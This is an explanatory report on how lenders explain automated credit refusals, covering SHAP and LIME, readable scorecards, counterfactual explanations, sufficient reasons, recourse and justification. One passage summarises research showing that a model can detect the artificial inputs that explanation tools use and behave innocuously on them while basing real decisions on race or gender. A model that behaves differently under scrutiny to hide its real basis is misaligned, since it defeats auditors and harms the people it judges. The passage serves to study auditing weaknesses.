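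LIME is one of the most popular of the many alternatives to SHAP. It creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 percent of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their everyday work. They also compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including a set of German credit records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most and in what order.

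Two methods can give different rankings without either being wrong. The two accepted averages do so for the invented applicant, and both are accurate. But if another standard method would have produced a different list of reasons, a lender can't defend its own list merely by saying that a standard method produced it. Anyone can look at the scorecard's points and see why the rankings differ, but a neural network has no such points to check them against.

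Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that even ordinary data preparation, such as sorting ages into bands, can change how important a feature appears, and therefore where it ranks. They warn that someone could use this to hide discrimination.

In the invented scorecard, the bank can change the ranking, even unintentionally, by splitting one factor into two. Compared with all applicants, the applicant's largest shortfall is 45 points for card balance, followed by 25 for history. Suppose she has two cards and the bank scores each as a separate factor, so that one accounts for 23 points of the shortfall and the other for 22. Her history then becomes the principal reason for the refusal, although her debts and score are unchanged.

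*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows that a lender could also design a model to make these methods give misleading explanations. Both methods test a model on made-up people, many with combinations of facts that no real person would have. The paper's models detected these cases and used harmless features to decide them, but based decisions about real people on a characteristic such as race or gender. LIME and SHAP often attributed those decisions to harmless features. The deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

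An honest bank has no reason to do this, but the duty to state reasons exists partly to expose discrimination, so it matters whether a dishonest lender can evade the method. A regulator who wanted to be sure would have to examine the model itself, or its decisions about many real applicants, instead of relying on the lender's lists.

### Using a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid the problem by not using opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would make the same calculation as the model, and nobody would need the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. With a readable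 model, the lender can take the reasons for a decision directly from the calculation that produced it.

Rudin argues that simple models often predict as well as opaque ones, or nearly as well, when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, as most lenders' data do. This matters because a lender with a less accurate model would refuse more good borrowers or accept more bad ones. A 2018 contest provides some evidence from lending. The credit scoring company FICO and several universities asked teams to build an opaque model from home-loan records and then explain it, but Rudin's team built a readable one instead. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that the accuracy of the best opaque and readable models differed by less than 1 percent.

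The result of one contest on one set of records may not hold for every lender. A company with much more varied data might gain more from a complex model, and even a small gain in accuracy could mean loans for people who would be refused under a simpler one. Those people might reasonably prefer a loan to a clearly explained refusal. Still, a lender that wants to use an opaque model for this reason should be able to show how much accuracy it gains. SCHUFA's move from 250 criteria to twelve suggests that at least one large bureau thought a model its customers can read would be good enough.

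Even when a model is readable, someone still has to choose the principal reasons. The invented scorecard is as readable as a model can be, yet it allowed two acceptable rankings. But because it is readable, the bank can enclose the points table, and a customer who doubts the bank's ranking can check the figures and make her own.

### What a ranked list leaves out

Even with an accurate method and a sensible comparison group, the applicant would receive only the ranked names of a few factors. She couldn't tell from the ranking whether the first factor lowered her score by three times as many points as the last or by only one point more. She also couldn't tell whether she missed the loan by 25 points or by 125, so she wouldn't know whether to apply again next year.

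The list also leaves out the factors that helped her. Compared with applicants just above the cutoff, she gained 30 points from her payment record, enough to offset all the points she lost for her short credit history. If she doesn't know this, she might miss a card payment while saving to reduce her balance. That would lose her 50 points, more than she could gain by cutting the balance from 85 to 40 percent of her limit.

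She also does not learn what the bank believed about her. "Card balance as a share of the limit" would be the correct reason to give both a customer who had used 85 percent of her limit and one whose true limit was missing from the bureau's records. The second customer might see the reason, remember that she owes a lot, and never ask what figure the bank used.

Finally, a factor's rank is a poor guide to whether changing it would have got her the loan. Income ranks last of her four shortfalls when she is compared with all applicants, and it isn't a shortfall when she is compared with those just above the cutoff. A lender using either accepted method probably wouldn't mention income, yet an income of €45,000 would have got her the loan.

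## Saying what would have changed the outcome

The applicant would have got her loan if her income had been €45,000 and the rest of her record had been the same. Each of three other changes would also have been enough on its own.

| Change | Points gained | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Card balance below half of her limit | 35 | 230 |
| No credit applications in the past six months | 30 | 225 |
| Seven years of credit history | 30 | 225 |
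| Income of €45,000 | 25 | 220 |

The easiest change for most people would be to stop applying for credit for six months, counting from the application the bank just refused. That requires neither extra money nor a better job. Yet every ranking of the applicant's shortfalls put credit applications third or lower. She can't learn from the rankings where to find the 25 points she needs.

A counterfactual explanation gives her that information directly. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies offer such explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, even where no law requires it. In their example, a lender tells a man that it refused him a loan because he earns £30,000 and would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000. The statement describes how the decision depends on facts about him.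 According to Huang and Grote, counterfactuals have since become the standard way in machine learning research to help people understand decisions and change later ones.

### Searching for the nearest approval

The applicant would also have got the loan with an income of €2 million, but nobody would find that helpful. Wachter and his co-authors want the smallest change that is enough. They borrow an idea from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the result is different, and turn it into a calculation:

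min<sub>*x*′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> [ λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′) ]

Here *x* stands for the applicant's actual facts and *x*′ for an imagined version of them. *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the imagined version, and *y*′ is the score she needs. The first term grows as *f*(*x*′) moves away from *y*′, and the second, *d*, grows as the imagined facts move away from the real ones. The number λ sets the weight given to reaching *y*′. The software finds the best *x*′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′.

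To measure the distance *d*, the software has to compare years with euros. Wachter and colleagues suggest this formula as a sensible first choice:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

MAD<sub>*k*</sub> is the median absolute deviation of fact *k*. To find it for income, the bank takes the median income of its past customers, works out how far each customer's income is from that median, and takes the median of those gaps. A change then counts as small if it is small compared with the usual differences between customers. The formula also tends to select large changes to one or two facts over small changes to many, which keeps the resulting sentence short.

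Suppose the median absolute deviations at the invented bank are five years of credit history, €10,000 of income, 20 percentage points of card balance and one credit application.

| Change | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of history and a balance of 75% | 1 ÷ 5 + 10 ÷ 20 | 0.7 |
| Seven years of history | 5 ÷ 5 | 1.0 |
| Income of €45,000 | 15,000 ÷ 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Balance of 49% | 36 ÷ 20 | 1.8 |
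| No recent applications | 4 ÷ 1 | 4.0 |

The nearest approval combines two small changes, each worth 15 points, for a score of 225. If the bank allows only one fact to change, it will tell the applicant that she would have been approved with seven years of credit history, which means waiting five years. The change she can make by waiting six months comes last, because few of the bank's customers apply for credit four times in six months.

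(The bank wouldn't need the first formula to find any of this. Software usually solves it by following the slope of the model's output, and a scorecard has no slope, only jumps at the edges of its bands. With 576 combinations of answers, the bank can simply try them all.)

The distances also depend on who the bank's other customers are. If card balances varied twice as much among them, the distance for the balance would fall to 0.9, and the balance would replace credit history as the nearest single change, even though the applicant's choices would be the same. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) criticize any scale that comes only from the lender's data, since one lender might treat $5,000 of extra income as equivalent to another year in a job, and a competitor might treat $10,000 that way. They would rather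 measure how much money, effort or time a change takes from the person who has to make it.

Wachter and her co-authors show how much the choice of measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test scores and race, and asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared differences, the software mostly altered the earlier grades, because grades cover a narrower range of numbers than test scores do. For one student it arrived at an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the formula above, it left that student's grades alone and changed only her test score, from 48 to 32.4. For two black students, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network was using race. The researchers recommend refining the measure for each task and giving people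 several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one.

### The facts that force the refusal

A list of changes doesn't explain why each one works. To understand that, the applicant needs to know which facts forced the refusal. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) calls the same thing an abductive explanation. This report uses the plainer term *sufficient set*.

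Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the idea with a college that admits anyone who has passed the entrance exam and also has a previous application, high grades, or work experience. Greg has passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. He has two sufficient sets, the exam with his earlier application and the exam with his work experience. The college would still admit him without the work experience, but it would not admit him if he had failed the exam, because the exam is in both sets.

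A set of facts about the loan applicant is sufficient for refusal if the bank would have to refuse her even with the best possible value for every other fact. Her credit history, card balance, income and recent applications give her 20 + 15 + 50 + 10 = 95 points. A perfect payment record would bring her total to only 195, so the bank must still refuse her, and these four facts form a sufficient set.

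All four facts are needed, because if any one of them could vary, a good enough value for it would get her the loan. She could reach 225 if the number of applications could vary, 235 if her income could, 255 if her credit history could, and 270 if her card balance could. She therefore has no other sufficient set, since any other set would have to leave out at least one of these four facts.

This answers her question "why?" better than a ranking does. It took all four facts together to sink her application, so a large enough improvement in any one of them would have saved it. Her payment record is not in the set, and no smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision includes it. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that, in general, a fact belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some smallest set of changes that can reverse the decision.

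Sufficient sets also give the right answer for the applicant who was refused because of her short credit history, to which SHAP gave a share of zero. Her short history is the only sufficient set.

### A second rule that also excludes her

Now suppose the bank has a fixed rule against lending to anyone who has been in a job for less than 12 months, and the applicant started hers eight months ago. Her score is still 195. She now has two sufficient sets, which have no fact in common:

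- eight months in her job
- two years of credit history, a balance of 85 percent, an income of €30,000 and four recent applications

Suppose the bank tells her only that her card balance was too high. That is true, and she would score 230 with a balance below half her limit. She spends two months paying off the card and applies again, but the bank refuses her again because she has been in her job for only ten months.

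In general, a set of changes can reverse a refusal only if it changes at least one fact in every sufficient set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this relationship between the two kinds of explanation by building on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults, but the argument can be made without the formal details.

If the applicant's changes leave every fact in one of the sufficient sets as it was, she will still be refused, because those facts are by definition enough for a refusal whatever the others are.

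The converse also holds, with a qualification. Suppose her changes touch every sufficient set, so the facts she leaves alone contain no complete sufficient set. If those unchanged facts still forced the refusal, one could remove them one at a time, as long as the rest still forced it, until no more could be removed. The facts left would then be a sufficient set, which contradicts the assumption. So the unchanged facts don't force the refusal, and some combination of values for the other facts would get her the loan.

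The rule identifies which facts have to change, but the bank must still work out how far, because only some values will reverse the decision. A balance of 60 percent changes a fact in the right set but brings her score only to 210. Changing too much can also fail. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier in which changing either of two facts reverses a decision and changing both restores it. Barocas and his co-authors imagine a credit model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more, so somebody who follows the advice to stay longer might overshoot.

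With the job rule in place, the applicant has to change the length of her employment and at least one of the other four facts. She can do both at once by staying in her job and making no credit applications for six months. She will then have been in the job for 14 months and will score 225.

Darwiche and Hirth also describe statements of the form "even if … because …", which would have spared her the wasted effort. The bank could have told her that it would refuse her even if she halved her card balance, because she has been in her job for less than a year. Lenders can't expect ordinary software to produce such warnings. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), researchers have typically considered only one type of counterfactual for an individual case, the closest alternative with a different result.

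Refusals with separate causes can be common. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. They have net assets over the $100,000 limit and own a home they could live in, and either fact alone bars them. If they hear only about the assets, they may reduce them below the limit, apply again and be refused again because of the home. To test explanations written by language models, Arunkumar went through every possible combination of facts under seven sets of rules, three for American benefits and four for access to computer systems. Under the public housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations that lead to a refusal have two or more sufficient sets.

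In six of the seven systems, at least 95 percent of the refusals with several sufficient sets had no single set that would have pointed the person to a change that worked. In the seventh, the sets shared a fact about the user's role, so naming any one of them would have been enough. The percentages give every combination of facts equal weight. Real applicants probably have fewer problems at once than a random combination does, so the share of real families in this position may be much lower.

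### What else a change changes

A counterfactual changes one or two facts and keeps the rest fixed, which people can seldom do. Barocas and his co-authors consider a man whose lender tells him to increase his income. If he takes a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero, and he may still not qualify. If he waits for a pay rise, his length of employment grows in the meantime, and he may qualify with a smaller rise than the lender told him he needed.

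Because of the job rule, this can mislead the applicant. Suppose she has been in her job for 14 months, so the rule doesn't affect her and the bank doesn't mention it. The bank tells her she needs to earn €45,000. She moves to a new employer who pays that, applies again with a score of 220, and is refused again because she has only just started. To prevent this, the bank would also have to tell her what must stay the same.

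Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that advice that ignores side effects can also be needlessly hard to follow. In their example, a lender adds a person's salary to five times her savings and approves her if the total reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, which gives $200,000. Under a counterfactual explanation, she would need to earn $100,000 or have $30,000 in savings. But suppose people in her position save 30 percent of what they earn. A $10,000 raise would then also add $3,000 to her savings, bringing her total to $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000). By their measure, getting that raise takes about half as much effort as saving another $5,000.

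In other cases the advice fails outright. A farmer who moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there may find that the cooler air cancels the gain. Karimi and his co-authors prove that, in general, a person can rely on a counterfactual only if the facts she changes don't affect any other fact in the model.

They therefore propose that the software search for actions instead of altered facts. It would take an action she could perform, work out its effects on everything else, and then check whether the model would approve her. They tried this on a set of German credit records. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938, the usual method's advice was to be six years older, while theirs was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the usual advice required on average 39 percent more change than theirs with one type of model and 65 percent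 more with another. The formula behind these percentages counts each change as a share of the full range of that fact, so they are no better a guide to real hardship than the distances in the bank's table.

The method also needs a correct account of what causes what. In the German example, the authors assumed which facts influence which, then estimated the relationships from the data. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) addresses the more realistic case in which nobody knows the exact relationships, and uses probabilities instead.

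Wachter and her co-authors anticipated this objection and replied that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to ordinary people, and that counterfactuals are useful without them, for example when somebody wants to check their data for mistakes. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check data, because correcting a wrong card limit in the bank's records doesn't affect the person's income or job. It is a weaker defence of using them as advice, because somebody who acts on advice is affected by everything the action changes.

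A bank could avoid the worst mistakes without a full causal model. Its staff know that changing jobs resets a person's time in their current job to zero, and that moving card debt to a new card requires a new credit application. They could check each recommendation against a short list of such connections before it goes into a letter.

### Costs the bank can't see and facts nobody can change

How hard a change is depends on the person's circumstances. Waiting six months is easy for someone who wants to replace her car next year, but useless to someone whose boiler has just broken. Changes also affect other parts of people's lives. Barocas and his co-authors mention a man who wants a new job for its health insurance and would be foolish to turn it down just to lengthen his employment record.

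The bank could give better advice if it knew about her boiler, her health and her family, but it has no duty to use that information in her interest. It would also have to invade her privacy in order to respect her choices, which Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox. The obvious way around this is to offer several options and let her pick. Huang and Grote report a philosophical argument by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien that such recommendations are valuable because they give people real options, so the options must be achievable and varied.

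Giving people a choice of changes doesn't make those changes equally hard for everyone. Researchers have trained models so that different groups need similar effort to turn a refusal into an approval. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), such methods are still relatively underdeveloped for credit scoring, with its particular mix of data and its effect on lenders' profits.

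Karimi and colleagues separate facts that can't change, such as race, from facts that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance. Between these are facts that change only through something else. An applicant can't raise her credit score directly, but it may rise when she pays off a debt. The length of her credit history is an awkward case, because it grows with time and she can't speed it up.

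The rule about sufficient sets shows when advice cannot help a person. If she can't change any of the facts in one of the sets, she will get the same answer whatever else she changes. Arunkumar found that this was common in the benefit rules. Among possible refusals with more than one sufficient set, facts that people couldn't reasonably be told to change were enough to force the result in 45 percent of cases for food assistance, 70 percent for student aid and 86 percent for public housing.

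A lender in that position should tell the person plainly that she can't qualify. Barocas and his co-authors warn that mentioning only the facts she can change, though it sounds kinder, can hide a decision that rested largely on something like race, and can persuade people they were to blame for a result they could never have changed.

### Whether the advice will still hold

When the applicant comes back in six months, the bank may have a different scorecard. Lenders routinely rebuild their models when the economy or their customers' behaviour changes, and their own advice can contribute to such changes. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out that when many people follow the same recommendation, they change the data from which the lender builds its next model, and that model may then reject them.

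The invented bank could easily do this to its customers. At present, most people with no recent credit applications didn't need to borrow, and they repay well. If the bank advises thousands of refused applicants to stop applying for six months, they will join that group without being any better at repaying. The bank will notice that the group has become riskier and may cut the points for having no applications from 40 to 30. The applicant, who followed the bank's advice, would then score 215 and be refused again. Advice to pay off debt is probably safer, because having less debt does make it easier to repay.

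In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König and his co-authors set a strict test for a method of giving advice. The new model must accept anyone the old model would have accepted after following the advice, however much of the new data comes from people who followed it. A lender can also make its advice reliable through a contract instead of better statistics. According to Barocas and his co-authors, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that someone who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has since changed.

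A promise to lend is risky for the bank. If a recession starts and borrowers begin to default, the bank will have to lend to some people it would then rather refuse. It could limit this risk by setting an end date and making the promise conditional on the rest of the applicant's record staying at least as good.

### Choosing the version that suits the bank

Any one of four changes would have altered the outcome for the applicant, and the bank can choose which one to tell her about. Suppose her debt is on the bank's own credit card. The bank would lose interest if she paid it off, but it loses nothing by telling her she needed an income of €45,000. A bank that wanted to keep her in debt could mention only income to her and to every applicant like her, without saying anything false.

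In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that such hacking undermines the ethical case for giving people "actionable" explanations, and that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead. Barocas and his co-authors describe another way to hack an explanation. A lender usually decides what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend. It can tell a careful borrower what she would have to change to get an expensive loan without mentioning that a different change would get her a cheap one. She may conclude that the expensive rate is the only one available to her.

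Every short explanation leaves something out, so counterfactuals share a weakness with the older method of listing principal reasons. American lenders can change those lists just by comparing applicants with a different group. But counterfactuals also give advice, which has a more direct effect on what people do next. A customer can simply follow a self-serving recommendation, without first having to draw a wrong conclusion as they would from a misleading ranking.

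Lenders would have less room for this if they had to list every change that would be enough on its own to reverse the decision. For the invented scorecard, that list takes four lines. A full list would not be practical for every model, because one decision can have a very large number of sufficient sets, as Darwiche and Hirth note. A long enough list would also reveal the model. A regulator could instead require each lender to fix its method of choosing before it sees any applications. For example, the lender could always name the change that most customers who were refused could make soonest. A lender could still pick a method that favours itself, but it would have to use the same method for everyone and defend it in public.

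### Advice or insight

An applicant can act on a counterfactual, unlike "the algorithm said no". It is less clear whether the counterfactual helps her understand how the bank reached its decision.

A second bank might ignore everything except the card balance and refuse anyone who has used half of her limit or more. Both banks could truthfully write to the applicant that she would have got the loan with a balance below half her limit. She could also get the loan by leaving the card alone and waiting six months, but only at the first bank, and she can't tell from the sentence which kind of bank she is dealing with. She could tell from the sufficient sets, because the card balance forces the refusal by itself at the second bank, but only together with three other facts at the first.

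Besides advising the applicant, the sentence truthfully states one way the decision depends on her record, which the refusal alone did not tell her. Wachter and her co-authors say they aren't trying to convey the logic inside the model. They hold that people can understand a decision through its dependence on facts outside the model. With enough such statements, the applicant could reconstruct the whole points table. But from this one alone, she couldn't work out whether a balance of 60 percent would have helped a little, or whether her brother would get a loan.

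A lender can supply both kinds of information. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes software that pairs the rule behind a decision with the changes that would reverse it. For example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car is refused a loan of 10,000. The software reports that he was refused because he is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000. It also reports that he would have got the loan if he had been over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if he had had a car and a job as a clerk. The software generates many similar applicants, runs the lender's model on each, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The rule therefore describes the tree, which may not match the model exactly. The invented bank avoids this problem because it can calculate everything from its own scorecard.

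With the job rule in force, the bank might write:

> You did not meet two of our requirements, and we would have refused you for either one alone. We lend only to people who have been in their job for at least 12 months, and you have been in yours for eight. We also require a score of 220, and yours was 195. Your short credit history, high card balance, income and recent credit applications together kept it below 220. Paying down your card would not be enough on its own, because you would still not meet the job requirement. If you stay in your job and apply for no other credit for six months, you will meet both requirements. You could come back after four months if your card balance is below half of your limit by then. We will honour this for a year, as long as nothing else in your record gets worse.

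The applicant can use this letter to plan, and she can see why one plan would work and another would not. She may still wonder what her card balance has to do with whether she will repay a loan, and whether it is fair for the bank to hold it against her.

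## Saying why those factors are allowed to count

Taylor imagines that a lender rejects her mortgage application and tells her that her lack of a long-term loan history made a difference. She could still reasonably ask why loan history matters. A long history might show that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might matter only because people with long histories tend to be well off, which Taylor says is arguably less fair and more likely to entrench inequality.

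The loan applicant could ask the same about her two years of credit history, which earned 20 of 80 points. Suppose two banks use exactly the same scorecard. Staff at one chose credit history as evidence of how people handle debt. Staff at the other chose it because they wanted rich customers, who might later buy investments, and had noticed that such people tend to have long histories. Both banks give her 195 points, with the same shortfalls, the same four changes and the same sufficient set. Nobody could learn either bank's reason by examining the model, so she would have to ask the people who chose the factor. An American lender could decline to answer, since Regulation B lets it name a factor without saying why it counts.

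Her question is partly about what the staff intended and partly about whether borrowers with short histories still miss more payments than equally well-off borrowers with long ones. Whatever their intentions, staff may pick a factor that works only as a sign of wealth, or one that works for better reasons. Repayment records can help answer only the question about borrowers.

Kolarova and Schmude observe in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2025) that people ask how an outcome came about and also why it is right. A description of the system doesn't directly address the second question because it doesn't connect the system's behaviour to any goal or principle.

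### Reasons, motives and causes

Philosophers of action count only some correct answers to "why?" as reasons. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anybody notices it. A *motivating reason* is a consideration, true or false, that somebody acts on. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. Because she is mistaken, the iron is not a normative reason for her to eat spinach, but it is still her motivating reason.

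Many causes of a decision are neither kind of reason. A loan officer might refuse a man a loan because she believes he is bankrupt, when the credit bureau has mixed up his file with his father's. His supposed bankruptcy would be her motivating reason. The bureau's mistake would also be a cause of the refusal, but she didn't act on it, because she didn't know about it.

The applicant wants to know the bank's reason for counting her credit history, and whether it is a good one. The bank's staff can have such reasons, but it is less clear whether a model can.

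### Whether a model can have reasons

Baum and colleagues think it can, in a reduced sense. They describe Herbert, a human resources manager who ranks a job applicant, April, among the top three candidates, while his company's software leaves her out. He has good but inconclusive grounds for favouring her. The software may have detected something he missed, or it may be biased against black women such as April. Unless he learns what its ranking was based on, he can't tell which, so any choice he makes is arbitrary and he isn't fully responsible for it.

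To help Herbert, Baum and colleagues propose explanations that state the software's motivating reasons. They count any information as a motivating reason if it plays the right role in producing the recommendation, even though the software isn't aware of it. If nobody can interpret the model directly, they suggest building a simpler model that approximates it, as LIME does, and reading the reasons from that.

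They also show why a counterfactual may not be enough for Herbert. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. The software may have counted the bribe against her, or it may only have stopped counting her Yale degree in her favour. Herbert might agree with one of these reasons and reject the other, but he can't tell from the counterfactual which one applied.

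By this standard, the invented scorecard has reasons. The applicant's balance of 85 percent played the required role, and a member of the bank's review team who knew this could check the figure and compare the scorecard's treatment of it with her own judgement. But she could not learn from the scorecard why a balance that high should earn only 15 points. The scorecard contains only the number, and any consideration behind it came from the people who set the points.

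Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends a similar view by comparing models with people. Judges and officials explain their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted, and others usually accept this without asking how their brains worked. Zerilli argues that when a model takes over a person's job, the same kind of explanation should normally be enough. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends treating a chess computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, because this makes its moves much easier to predict. Zerilli requires only that the explanation be short and predict the model's behaviour at least as well as people's explanations predict theirs. He doesn't claim that models literally have beliefs.

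A short account can predict a complicated system's results well. Zerilli mentions an American tool that assesses offenders using 137 variables, although researchers could predict its results from just age and the number of previous convictions. He also describes an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. The account "It believes that snow means a wolf" is short, predicts the classifier's mistakes, and shows that the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

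The equivalent for the loan would be "the model believes that people who have used most of their card limit tend to fall behind." This is also short, and the applicant could use it to predict that a lower balance would help. But she can't judge the decision as easily, because few people know how well a card balance predicts missed payments, while everybody knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. Zerilli accepts that his explanations let people assess a decision only if they already know the field, such as prudent lending.

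He also accepts that experts may be unable to assess a pattern they don't understand. One medical model linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that asthma protects people. When nobody has found an explanation for a pattern, knowing what the pattern is doesn't settle whether to rely on it.

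Zerilli notes that a parole officer may have a hidden interest in releasing a prisoner, whereas a model has no ulterior motives, so people can safely assume it is only performing its assigned task. This holds for the scorecard, but the bank's staff may have ulterior motives. If they chose credit history in order to attract rich customers, an explanation limited to the beliefs and goals attributed to the model would omit the motive the applicant has most cause to complain about.

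Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both Zerilli's view and that of Baum and colleagues. Graff divides theories of reason explanations into causal and interpretative ones. On causal theories, the agent's states or dispositions produce the act, and they must include an attitude that something counts in favour of the act. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to such an attitude. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker saw things that way, and such questions make sense only if the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that models do not meet this condition.

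A loan officer and a scorecard differ most when an applicant asks further questions. If the applicant asks why high card balances matter, the officer might say she worries that they leave people no room for an unexpected bill. The applicant could then ask whether that applies to somebody who pays off her card every month, and the officer might change her mind. The scorecard contains no answer to either question.

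Baum and colleagues could reply that they never attributed such attitudes to software, only information that plays a certain role. The dispute is then partly about the word "reason", and neither side has shown that a model can supply the bank's grounds for using a factor. But the dispute still matters for how the bank writes its letters. Graff warns that talk of a model's reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on the model too much. If the bank wrote that its model "considered your history too short", the applicant might imagine that something had weighed her case and could be persuaded. She would be less likely to think so if the bank wrote that her history earned 20 points.

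### Stated reasons as commitments

Those who defend the comparison with people also point out that people explain themselves badly. In one experiment, psychologists asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. If people invent reasons afterwards, it seems unfair to demand better of software.

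Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that when people give reasons, they describe themselves and also commit themselves to acting accordingly. When the psychologists later repeated the choice, participants kept choosing the face they had defended. In another study, people unwittingly gave reasons for the opposite of their stated opinion on a policy, and many still held the new opinion a week later. A reason can therefore be false when a person first gives it and become true of her later decisions. Other people reinforce the commitment by criticising anyone who says one thing and does another.

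Explanation software has no such effect on the model it describes. Suppose an opaque model rejects an applicant because of her card balance, but LIME wrongly identifies her short credit history as the reason. The model will go on treating credit histories as before, and the explanation will stay wrong until a person corrects it. If a loan officer gave the same false reason and then accepted somebody with an equally short history and a similar record, the applicant could accuse the officer of inconsistency. The officer would therefore probably try to make later decisions consistent with the reason she had given.

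Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than models for this reason. He knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. Consistency also doesn't make a reason good, since an officer could come to apply a prejudice consistently. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that explanation software can help with justification in science by providing public reasons for accepting an opaque system's results.

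Peters's objection has less force against the invented scorecard, which gives every two-year history 20 points until somebody changes the table. But people can change it, and Peters deliberately leaves aside cases in which people work together with a readable model, as a bank's staff do with a scorecard. If the staff write that they use card balances because balances predict missed payments, they make a commitment that the scorecard can't make. Customers can hold them to it if later figures show no connection.

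### Judging the results instead

Taylor considers whether a model might have reasons "by proxy", borrowed from the company that uses it. She accepts the idea but points out that companies often keep those reasons secret too. Asking the system seems to her as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on her. She concludes that people should judge opaque systems by their outcomes. If a lender's decisions consistently favour the rich, people can object to that without finding out why it happens. Taylor compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face instead of what misogynists think.

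This approach can identify harm that nobody intended. The two banks with the same scorecard would get the same verdict because they would turn away the same people, even though only one set out to attract the rich. An auditor could also apply the approach to a model that nobody understands.

But an audit leaves the individual applicant without much of what she needs. If it finds that the bank refuses 30 percent of applicants under thirty and 30 percent of older ones, she still doesn't know whether the bureau has her correct card limit, what she could change, or why her history counts. If it finds that the bank refuses 45 percent of the younger group and 25 percent of the older, she has grounds for suspicion, but the bank may answer that younger borrowers miss more payments. To assess that answer, she needs the bank's evidence for the factors it uses.

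Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy, and leaves this question to a more developed proposal. She also says that if a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons. By that reasoning, the invented bank has little excuse for not giving its reasons, because anybody can read its scorecard and the people who chose the factors can explain why.

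### Requiring a justification by law

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, would also stop looking for motivating reasons inside a model, but they want more than good outcomes. They compare a justification with an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to find out what actually motivated her. Babic and colleagues argue that people who face automated decisions, including decisions about loans, have a right to a justification in this sense, and that the people responsible for a decision deserve blame if there is no adequate justification for it.

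A bank could exploit this by offering a respectable ground that it never acted on. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, and a hidden preference for rich customers seems a milder case of the same problem. Even if the respectable ground is sound, the bank's real motive affects what it will do later. A bank that wanted rich customers would not want to drop credit history even after it stopped predicting repayment.

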